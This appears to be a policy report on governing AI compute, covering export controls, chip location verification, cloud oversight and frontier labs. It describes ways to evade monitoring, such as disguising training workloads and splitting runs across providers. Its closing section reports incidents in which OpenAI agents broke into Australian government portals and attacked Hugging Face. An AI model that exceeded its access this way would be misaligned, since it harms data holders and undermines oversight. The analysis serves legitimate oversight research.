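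How excludable accelerators are depends on the comparison. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, so the controls keep nearly all accelerators out of smugglers' hands. But by the same estimate they are about a third of the computing power in China, and at the top of the range they would be more than half.

*Illustration 15.* Epoch AI's figures imply that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production. This example assumes that it would have obtained 4 million without the controls, and leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. With no smuggling, effective exclusion would be 70 percent. With 290,000 smuggled it is 63 percent, with 660,000 it is 54 percent, and with 1.6 million it is 30 percent.

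The controls therefore had a substantial effect in every case, but nobody knows whether they denied China a third of the chips it wanted or nearly two thirds. The guess about the 4 million adds uncertainty.

The capability of AI chips is easier to quantify than their location, because a chip's export rating (TPP) doesn't change when it crosses a border. Nvidia can count the chips it ships, but the highest estimate of how many reached China is more than five times the lowest.

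### Locating a chip by signal delay

An authority could get better information from the chip itself. Advanced accelerators contain a unique cryptographic key that lets a chip prove its identity to a distant computer, which is called attestation. Delay-based location verification, also known as ping-based verification, combines attestation with a time measurement. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs a reply with its key, and the landmark measures how long the round trip took.

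Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the time a signal takes to reach a chip and return sets an upper limit on how far away the chip is. If the round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the chip is within 2,000 kilometers. It's usually much closer, because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. A slow connection can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

*Illustration 16.* The nearest part of China to Singapore is the island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometers away. If a chip reported to be in Malaysia responds to a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometers of the landmark and can't be in China. A chip reported to be in Thailand would have to respond to a Bangkok landmark within about 8 milliseconds to rule out China, because southern Yunnan is about 800 kilometers from the city. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from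 the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to respond within about 1.5 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays could easily exceed.

The method therefore works best where landmarks are close to the chips and China is far away. Much of the known smuggling passed through Malaysia and Singapore, which fit this description quite well.

Developers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The top of that range is about what the 30 servers that Malaysia seized were worth. Because companies can install the method as a software update, it could cover some chips they have already bought.

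Someone determined could still try to defeat location verification by gaining control of a landmark or by using private network connections faster than the verifier assumes. Adding more landmarks near high-risk countries and recording where each chip is supposed to be would make both harder.

A larger gap is that the chip must be switched on and connected, so chips in a warehouse, a cargo plane or a customs shed can't respond. The seized Malaysian servers were at an airport, and the shipments that C4ADS traced were also in transit, so much of the best-documented smuggling happened where this method doesn't work. US authorities have used other tools there, reportedly hiding tracking devices in server shipments they thought smugglers might divert (SiliconANGLE, 2025, citing Reuters).

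An authority can learn something from chips that fail to respond if it knows which chips should be responding. For example, it should inspect a buyer who received 5,000 accelerators six months ago and has connected none of them. To identify such buyers, it needs a registry of who holds which chips and a deadline for installing them, since honest buyers often store chips while they wait for a building or a power connection.

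### Comparing ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that an authority could introduce within about a year. They judge how effective and established each method is, and how much access it requires.

| Method | What it checks | Effectiveness | Maturity | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Location | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Location | High | Established | Invasive |
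| Remote video from fixed cameras | Location | Medium | Relatively established | Invasive only to set up |
| Video walkthrough led by an auditor | Location | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return a chip | Location | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |
| Signal delay | Location | High | Novel | Not invasive |
| Stricter know-your-customer checks | User | Medium | Established | Not invasive |
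| Audits of those checks | User | Medium | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Use | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing supplied to cloud customers | Use | Medium | Novel | Relatively invasive |

The three methods with high ratings all check location. No method for checking users or uses is rated above medium, which is expected because it is hard to see what a data center is computing. Signal delay is the only method that combines high effectiveness with little intrusion, but it is one of the least tested.

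Avellar and Grunewald's ratings are their own judgments, and CSET's Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen disagree with some of them. The CSET researchers ask whether a method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They reviewed five categories and found that only physical inspections and one form of geolocation, signal delay, currently meet all four requirements. They think mailing chips in for inspection is not secure, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests as highly effective. Avellar and Grunewald do acknowledge that the staff who receive a returned chip would have to be able to tell a genuine one from a substitute.

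CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in none of them did physical inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on any single assumption, though all the scenarios could share a mistake. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in signal delay and recommends inspections to follow up on its leads.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips rather than every chip, and the mathematics of sampling is the same whether they visit the chips or owners send them in.

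Suppose a company reports 10,000 accelerators but has secretly sold 10 percent of them. If an authority asks to see 20 randomly chosen chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. If the company had sold only 1 percent, the chance would be 18 percent, and the authority would need to ask for about 300 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding one missing.

Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests to add little to the work of a data center, which already replaces failed chips. In the Nvidia fleet they cite, about 0.45 percent of chips needed replacing each year. Their argument is good for a fleet of 100,000, where 20 requests would add to about 450 ordinary replacements, but weak for a fleet of 10,000, where 300 requests would be almost seven times the usual number of replacements. Sampling is therefore a burdensome way to catch small diversions, and a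 careful smuggler would keep diversions small.

Inspections also depend on the honesty of the people being inspected. Prosecutors in the 2026 Supermicro case allege that the defendants sent servers to China and then deceived inspectors about them.

BIS has too few people to visit many sites. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million budget the administration requested for 2027 would be enough to fix this, so they would rely on exporters and accredited private auditors. No system for accrediting auditors exists yet.

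### Counters inside the chip

An accelerator's location does not show how it is being used. To learn that, an authority might read the chip's performance counters, which are small circuits that count events such as arithmetic operations and memory reads. Engineers use them to diagnose slow programs. Nvidia's monitoring software can already report the share of time that a chip's matrix units are busy, its memory traffic, and its power draw.

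Outsiders who estimate training compute have to guess the chips' utilization, which leaves a factor-of-two uncertainty. Counters on the chips could measure utilization, and accurate readings would remove most of that uncertainty. Weeks of heavy arithmetic and constant traffic between chips would also suggest training rather than inference, although scientific simulations can look similar.

The main weakness is that the chip's owner controls the computer that reads the counters, so an authority receiving its reports has to trust the owner, however precise the circuit is. To raise the grade from low to medium, the chip would have to sign its readings with a key that the owner can't extract. Counters also can't show which chips were working on the same model, so someone would have to combine readings from thousands of chips. Ansari's timetable for hardware governance mechanisms suggests that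 trustworthy counters are not close.

The nearest thing in use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025. World Journal's Chinese-language article *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes it as a small program on the customer's server that collects basic information about the GPUs and the server and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. It has no built-in GPS and no remote off switch. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in AI chips) outside the United States to use the program. The program is free, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

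Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Even if all of them were Blackwell B200s, they would amount to about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but it hasn't announced penalties for customers who refuse. Its strongest penalty is probably to stop selling to them, which would matter much more to a company that needs new chips every year than to a front company that needs only one delivery.

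### Licensed sales of the H200

Authorities sometimes choose to let chips through. On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration said it would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 in China. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever approved for export there. Officials made the change partly because they worried that Huawei was becoming a real competitor, which would make the controls less useful. McGuire disagrees, and Epoch AI's low estimates of Huawei's output support him. Under the new policy, officials review sales case by case, and the chips carry a 25 percent tariff.

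*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, from licensing records that a House committee chair released, that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026. They included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. If all 880,000 were H200s, which equal H100s in rated speed, they would provide a third more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

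None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. US export controls did not stop these shipments, because the US government had licensed the sales. To help its own industry, the Chinese government has discouraged purchases of American AI chips, with exceptions for some large companies. So China's access to these chips depended on decisions by Nvidia and possibly by Beijing. An authority that can exclude buyers may choose not to, so a high excludability grade would not predict whether it will deny access.

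### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would turn location verification from a company policy into law. It would make the Commerce Department require exported advanced chips to have a security mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including inspections and signal delay.

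That choice could matter more than the bill's passage. Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text mentions "periodic" inspections, but inspectors need to arrive at random or at short notice so that a company can't prepare. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations among the options. Attestations would leave detectability low, because the government would learn only what companies chose to report.

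The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors it, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do what it asks. According to Newsroom America, which relayed the interview, they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to questions. Foster has an interest in the bill, so his account is not strong evidence by itself. But Nvidia's actions support his account, since the company is developing location verification that uses communication delays to its own servers and now plans to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers.

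Calling delay tests untested is fairer than calling them infeasible. Nobody has yet published results from a large deployment, so the share of compliant chips that would fail is unknown. If it were 1 percent, testing a million compliant exported chips would produce 10,000 false leads.

Opponents also say that controls drive customers away. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites with no American parts, and the American industry suffered. The precedent is real, but satellites had capable foreign suppliers, while a buyer who rejects Nvidia today would find few chips of similar quality elsewhere. The argument also applies more to a ban on sales than to a location check, which is a small burden on an honest buyer.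 It would be stronger if Chinese accelerators improved enough for export, or if foreign governments came to distrust American software in their data centers.

The bill's sponsors want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, so its immediate prospects depend on the NDAA. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate version included the Chip Security Act. It also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment.

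The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. The Trump administration had commented on the proposals but had not endorsed them. In early December 2026, Congress was still considering the measures, and lawmakers had been circulating revised wording.

### Grades

A rule about where accelerators may go governs whoever holds them, so Nvidia, the server builders and customs agencies count as third parties.

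| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Low | After a resale, an authority usually has to rely on the holder's documents or permission to inspect |
| Excludability | Medium | Controls stop most new sales to China, but smuggled chips supply perhaps a third of its computing power |
| Quantifiability | Medium | Chip designers can count and rate what they sell, but nobody can count what each holder has |

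The low grade for detectability is the most open to dispute, because customs officers, journalists and prosecutors have all found diverted chips without the holders' help. But they uncovered particular schemes, which does not help an authority find out where a given chip is. Using signal delay to verify location would raise the grade to medium for chips that are installed and connected, because holders could not easily lie about where those chips are. A holder could still refuse to connect a chip, but the refusal would attract attention if the authority had a registry.

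Location verification would improve excludability more for new sales than for chips already sold. An authority that finds a diverted chip in China still can't take it back, but it can block further sales to the reseller that sold it. But front companies are easy to replace, so this deterrent would work best on established server builders and cloud providers that expect to keep buying.

A registry would improve quantifiability most, provided that regular checks on buyers kept it accurate after resale. The grade would then be securely medium, whereas the current medium combines an exact count at the factory with a fivefold range of estimates for China. It would not be high, because the authority would still need the companies' records.

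## Cloud providers against the criteria

A cloud provider keeps its accelerators in its own buildings and sells only the use of them, whereas a company that sells accelerators soon loses track of them. The provider knows who is paying and for how many hours, and it can end the service. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that governments should therefore use providers as intermediaries in regulating the most capable AI models, much as they use banks against money laundering. Few providers can host frontier training, so governments would deal with far fewer companies than they do in banking.

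The paper gives providers four roles. It doesn't sort them by criterion, but the match is fairly clear.

| Role | What the provider does | Criteria it relies on | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects customers' models and data from theft | Excludability, of the model rather than the chip | Adequate against ordinary criminals, not against state-backed hackers |
| Record keeper | Records who used which hardware and for how long | Detectability and quantifiability | High, since providers already do this |
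| Verifier | Checks customers' identities and what they say about their work | Detectability and quantifiability | Likely for identity, type of work and amount, but not for details of code or data |
| Enforcer | Limits or ends a customer's access | Excludability | High for an account, but not possible for a particular model |

The last entry matters if an authority wants to stop a specific model, such as one that is spreading like a computer worm. A provider can close the account of a customer it knows is running the model, but it can't search its data centers for other copies without reading customers' code.

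### What billing records reveal

Cloud providers have to know what hardware a customer rented and for how many hours in order to bill them, and customers can hardly falsify either. Providers also monitor their machines for faults, which gives them data on power draw and traffic between servers, and some record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, who said they often collect this kind of data to understand customers' work and improve their service. Providers don't normally see the code, the training data or the model's settings.

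The records are still informative. A customer who rents tens of thousands of accelerators joined by a fast network is probably training a large model. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, pass data between servers in regular patterns, and exchange little with the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, would receive requests from outside all day.

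Size is the most useful clue. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US order, would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 10^15 operations per second, the number is closer to 38,000. Either way, a provider has so few customers of this size that it could examine each one and ignore nearly everyone else.

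Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider list the hardware configurations it offers that could efficiently train a frontier model. The provider would verify the identity of anyone who asks for one and collect a declaration of what the customer plans to do. Software would then compare the declaration with the pattern of use, and staff would investigate when the result is unclear.

### Recognizing AI training

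The main evidence that software can do this comes from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which records how more than 3,000 jobs used their accelerators. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on these records were 95 percent accurate at "distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures". Ansari describes the same result as identifying AI training, which may not mean the same thing. Telling one kind of neural network from another is a different task from telling a neural network from a climate simulation, and a regulator mostly needs to do the second.

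Heim and colleagues have doubts about applying the result to commercial clouds. The researchers ran most of the example jobs themselves, so the jobs were probably more uniform than real customers' work. They also tested few sizes and types of hardware. An error rate of 5 percent may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to the government. A provider that screened 200 large rentals a year would misjudge about 10. That would be tolerable if the provider phoned those customers, but not if it cut them off.

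A larger problem is that nobody in these experiments was trying to fool the classifier, so it learned what undisguised AI work looks like. A customer who wanted to hide AI work could use unusual number formats, add meaningless network traffic, or choose a less efficient algorithm that uses the chips differently.

*Illustration 17.* Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which are disguised training runs that the authority wants to find. If the classifier labels 95 percent of the honest jobs correctly but misses all 10 disguised runs, its overall accuracy is still about 94 percent.

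Accuracy among cooperative users is almost no evidence of accuracy among unwilling ones. Ansari rates workload classification as ready to use where customers cooperate, but notes that nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion.

Heim and colleagues reply that disguise is expensive. If a training run costs $50 million and the disguise wastes a fifth of the computing, the customer pays about $12 million more for the same model. The extra cost would deter a company trying to avoid paperwork, but a government that wanted a secret military model would probably pay it.

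### Split work and false names

A customer can also hide a large run by dividing it among providers so that none of them sees the whole. This resembles structuring, in which criminals break up a large payment to stay under a reporting limit.

*Illustration 18.* A customer needs 38,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations. It could rent them from three providers in turn, for 30 days each, and carry the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider would count only about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, but it would see 38,000 chips working at once, which is the rate of a reportable run. If the customer instead rented 12,700 chips from each provider for the full 90 days, each would see only a third of the operations and a third of the rate.

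Heim and colleagues recommend that providers measure the rate as well as the total, which would catch the first method. The second is harder to catch, but it requires the customer to train one model across three sites, and the slower links between them make training less efficient.

They also argue that structuring becomes impractical at the frontier. A clearly better model usually needs about ten times as much computing as its predecessor, so if the threshold is just above existing models, a customer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers. Few providers have that much capacity to rent. This is a good argument about the next generation of models, but it doesn't apply to a customer who wants to go only slightly over the threshold and can split the work between two providers.

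Pooling records would help in both cases. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for each provider to add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's code. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform through which providers could share such information, like the ones banks use to share signs of fraud. But splitting work is not suspicious in itself. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, OpenAI gets most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its computing from Google and Amazon.

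Pooled records are useful only if a customer appears under the same name everywhere, and names are the easiest part of a provider's records to falsify. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, points out that shell companies can hide who owns a customer and virtual private networks can hide where its users are. Avellar and Grunewald propose that companies record a customer's parent companies, directors and large shareholders, then check them against sanctions lists with commercial software, which can miss owners who are not in its data. Comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business would expose a small biology laboratory that rents an enormous cluster, but not a front company that claims to be an AI developer.

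Heim and colleagues think providers can still verify identities by borrowing the stricter checks banks use for risky clients, which may include commissioning an intelligence report on a client's real owners. The small number of customers makes this affordable. A $100,000 investigation would add only 0.1 percent to the cost of a $100 million rental.

### Ending access, and the reach of the law

Unlike a chip seller, a cloud provider can slow a customer's work, limit the customer to fewer chips or close the account on the day it learns of a problem. An authority can use this power only through providers subject to its laws.

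For years US law made little use of this power. Export rules cover the sale of a chip, but a Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia doesn't move it anywhere. Avellar and Grunewald report that as of July 2026 the rules did not directly regulate cloud access, with a narrow exception. Americans could need a license to help train a model for a company based in a country under a US arms embargo if they knew the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

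Tan distinguishes two gaps. BIS could have restricted rentals from foreign data centers by attaching conditions to the licenses for their chips, but historically had not. For data centers in the United States it had few tools, because selling chips to a company operating there isn't an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Tan finds solid evidence that Chinese companies use foreign data centers, but much less information about their use of American ones. Chinese companies probably prefer to rent abroad because the US government can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

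Several cases of Chinese companies gaining access to Nvidia chips abroad are public. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. In December 2025, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tan stresses that these arrangements were legal. More recently, the Trump administration alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centers. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* says Moonshot reportedly sought access in Europe too.

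Tan raises the objection that individual rentals may be too small to matter, since INF Tech's chips could refine an existing frontier model but were "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. Whether they were too few depends on the model. If the chips were B200s, they equaled about 5,750 H100s, which at 34 percent utilization could have repeated DeepSeek-V3's main training run in about 20 days, while Grok 4's run would have taken more than eight years. Tencent's 15,000 B200s equal about 37,500 H100s, almost exactly the number needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations.

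The Remote Access Security Act, a bill meant to close both gaps, would treat remote access to controlled chips as an export. If BIS then issued rules, providers would have to verify that their customers were unrestricted or licensed, and those in the United States or abroad could face civil and criminal penalties. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The revised version passed the House in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by November 17, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access to AI*.

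On November 16, 2026, without waiting for the bill, BIS issued an interim final rule to tighten controls on remote access to advanced chips. Agencies can usually put such rules into force before considering public comments. According to Mint, the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around restrictions through data centers in third countries. It therefore seems to address the first of Tan's gaps, but closing the second may still require the bill.

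The Cloud Security Act, a weaker bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), by the news agency IANS. This could help providers that already want to report a customer, but a provider that profits from the customer could stay silent.

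CNBC reported that Nvidia had set its own limit and would not sell chips to customers who rent more than 50 percent of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Because the limit is a share, larger providers can rent more GPUs to Chinese companies. A provider with 100,000 GPUs could rent 50,000 to them and still buy more. Nvidia can enforce the limit only if it knows who the provider's customers are.

Some people would rather leave the gaps open. Tan describes an argument that the US government can cut off cloud access only once, so it should save the threat until Chinese AI becomes more dangerous. Another argument is that US intelligence agencies can see what Chinese developers are doing on American clouds, because the law lets them collect information about foreigners abroad from American providers. An authority that excludes a customer from rented computing would therefore lose some of its ability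 to detect what that customer does. This second argument is much weaker for foreign-owned data centers, where the agencies have less access.

### How much computing China rents

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of American computing power. The upper figure starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts as sold from 2022 through 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing leaves about 16 million. Removing the data centers set aside for US frontier laboratories leaves about 11 million, and sorting through the remaining small owners reduces that to about 9 million.

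The 9 million figure is the total amount available to rent, which Chinese companies share with every other cloud customer. The lower figure is based on rentals by Chinese companies that journalists have confirmed. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower end if the reports are accurate, but they include only rentals that someone discovered. The estimates differ thirteenfold because providers disclose so little. If providers track the total, King knows of none that shares it with the public or the US government.

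ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million falls within the range. ChinaTalk checked it against the computing power Chinese models need, but that check supports the total for China much more than the rented part. If the need were 20 percent lower or higher than estimated, subtracting the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China would leave between about 440,000 and 1.6 million rented. The demand estimate involves a lot of guesswork, according to its author.

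The estimated effect on China also depends on what the rented chips are compared with. King says that rentals could be raising China's computing power by more than 60 percent. But 670,000 rented chips would add about 37 percent to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million. They would still outnumber the 452,000 that ChinaTalk estimates smugglers brought in over two years.

### Chip-hours and audits

These estimates are poor because outsiders make them without the providers' records, which measure computing well. Providers bill by the chip-hour (one accelerator for one hour), and both sides have a reason to get the number right, since the provider wants to be paid and the customer doesn't want to overpay.

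Multiplying chip-hours by a chip's peak speed gives the most computing a customer could have done, which Heim and colleagues call the theoretical compute budget. To estimate how much the customer did, a provider can use the chips' performance counters, memory traffic, or power draw. Power draw is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to work. Even a perfect measurement would give only an upper limit on the computing used for any one model, because the customer may have divided it among several. Network records can lower that limit if they show that two groups of servers had no way to communicate, and so could not have worked together on one model.

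Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the computing that providers supply. BIS might, for example, let a foreign provider buy US chips only if it limits how much computing it sells to non-US customers. The provider would report each customer's total computing use twice a year and check the sum of all jobs against the chip-hours it had billed.

*Illustration 19.* A foreign provider owns 20,000 accelerators, or about 43.7 million chip-hours in a 91-day quarter. Its invoices account for 35 million, and it reports 4 million as idle. The missing 4.7 million chip-hours equal about 2,100 accelerators running all quarter, nearly as many as INF Tech used in Indonesia. If the provider claimed those chip-hours were idle too, an auditor could check the claim against the data center's electricity bills.

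The audit resembles nuclear accounting, and it has an advantage over counting chips worldwide, since the auditor knows how many chips the provider started with. That number has to be right, because a provider that hid 2,000 chips from the auditor could rent them out without leaving a gap in the accounts.

### Privacy and competition

Customers trust cloud providers with trade secrets, medical records and private messages, and may not want them to become informants. This objection is stronger when rules are broad. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making US providers verify the identities of all their foreign customers. Critics said this would invade privacy and hurt American providers without doing much against hackers.

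Heim and colleagues would limit the checks to the few companies that rent enough computing for frontier AI. They note that strict privacy laws such as the EU's protect people's data much more than companies' data. Providers could also keep most records to themselves and report only suspected violations. These are good replies as long as the computing threshold for checks stays high, which depends on regular reviews.

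A technical answer is confidential computing, which protects code and data in a sealed part of a chip, even from the provider. Nvidia's H100 supports it. The sealed part can also sign a statement about what it ran, so a developer might prove that it ran a required safety test without revealing the model. Heim and colleagues say that nobody has yet fully validated such proofs in commercial use. Confidential computing also makes it harder to check a customer who refuses to offer proof.

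Foreign customers also worry that a provider's home government will see their data. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to make Microsoft give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, and China's intelligence law requires Chinese companies to help the state. Europe's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report on customers from allied countries to those customers' own governments. That might satisfy a German company and its government, but it doesn't solve the problem for customers in rival countries, who are the main targets of export controls.

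One objection is that checks would hurt competition, because Microsoft can absorb their cost more easily than a small provider can. Heim and colleagues expect only a limited effect, because the rules would apply only to providers with very large clusters and to customers spending tens of millions of dollars or more. But they warn that stricter requirements could keep smaller companies out of the market, and that sharing customer data among providers could raise antitrust problems.

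Rules in one country can also push business to another. Tan reports a forecast that the market for data center space in Southeast Asia will grow 42 percent faster than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years. If American rules make rentals there too much trouble, data center owners might switch to Chinese chips. This risk is small for now because few Chinese chips are available for export.

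Heim and colleagues propose discouraging such moves by selling advanced chips only to countries that supervise their cloud providers. Access to American banks already depends similarly on a country's rules against money laundering. The approach would use the United States' control over chip sales, which is strong before delivery, to influence foreign providers it can't regulate directly. It would work only while the United States and its allies make much better chips than anyone else.

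### Developers that own their data centers

Using providers as intermediaries works best when the provider and the customer are separate companies. Google and Meta train models in their own data centers, so they have no outside provider to keep independent records. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so that a company could not escape them by saying it had no customers, but the company would then be reporting on itself.

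Partnerships fall in between. Microsoft and Amazon have invested in laboratories that rent from them, and they gain when those laboratories advance quickly. Heim and colleagues think this gives partners unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommend outside scrutiny, whistleblower programs and perhaps direct inspections, along with rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Collusion is somewhat harder when a laboratory rents from several providers, because a false report would have to agree with all their records.

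A developer that objects to being monitored can also buy accelerators and build its own data center if it has enough money, though that takes much longer than opening a cloud account. Strict rules on renting would give the largest developers another reason to build.

### Grades

These grades are for a rule that governs the customer, with an independent provider as the third party.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
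|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Medium | Providers can see large rentals and the likely type of work, but only if they cooperate, and shell companies can hide who the customer is |
| Excludability | Medium | A provider can close an account at once, but the customer may find another provider or one outside the authority's reach |
| Quantifiability | Medium | Billing records measure chip-hours accurately, but the authority has to get them from the provider |

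The medium rating for quantifiability is the most secure, because customers can't easily alter billing records and auditors can compare them with the provider's chips and electricity use. Excludability could rise to high if providers shared the names of banned customers and governments closed the gaps for data centers at home and abroad. The detectability rating is the least secure, because it falls to low when the customer is a well-disguised front company and the provider has little more than the customer's own account of who it is.

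## Frontier laboratories against the criteria

A cloud provider knows how much computing a customer buys but little about the model the customer trains with it. Frontier laboratories know far more about their models, and they are easy to find because only a few companies build the most capable models. But an authority learns what happens inside those companies mainly from the companies' own reports.

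### A breach in Australia

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. This one had already failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

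| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

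OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. The company emailed its notice to a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw it about a day and a half later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first but should have given notice much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

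A rule requiring prompt notice could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but not the 54 days OpenAI took before that to find out what its agent had done.

Victims sometimes notice an AI agent's activity before its developer does. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An outsider with good security logs can therefore detect an agent's activity, but may not be able to tell whose agent it was.

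The Medicare breach was one of many. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* describes one case in which a model researching wildfires sent crafted queries to a national parks database to work out details that the service wasn't meant to expose. Worldwide, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. That is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic searched as thoroughly as OpenAI eventually did, which outsiders can't judge either.

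### Models that only the laboratory uses

The Medicare agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Researchers use the term "internal deployment" for a company's use of a model in its own work, often before release. Some models stay at this stage or close to it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of selected companies, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too powerful for broad release. Everyone else had to rely on what Anthropic and those companies chose to publish about it.

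Outsiders can't test a model they can't use. A cloud provider can see that its chips are busy, but not whether they are running a public model or an unreleased one. Accidents are therefore the main outside evidence of internal deployment, but they are a poor sample because outsiders don't see the dangerous things an agent does within the company's own network.

Laws that apply when a developer releases a model also miss this stage. The EU's AI Act mostly concerns models that a company puts on the market. California's frontier law goes further by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, but the developers assess the risks and write the summaries themselves.

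### What auditors and embedded evaluators could see

An authority could learn more if independent specialists worked inside the laboratories. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept such specialists, called embedded evaluators. How much an evaluator could learn depends on the access the company gives.

| Access | What an outsider could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
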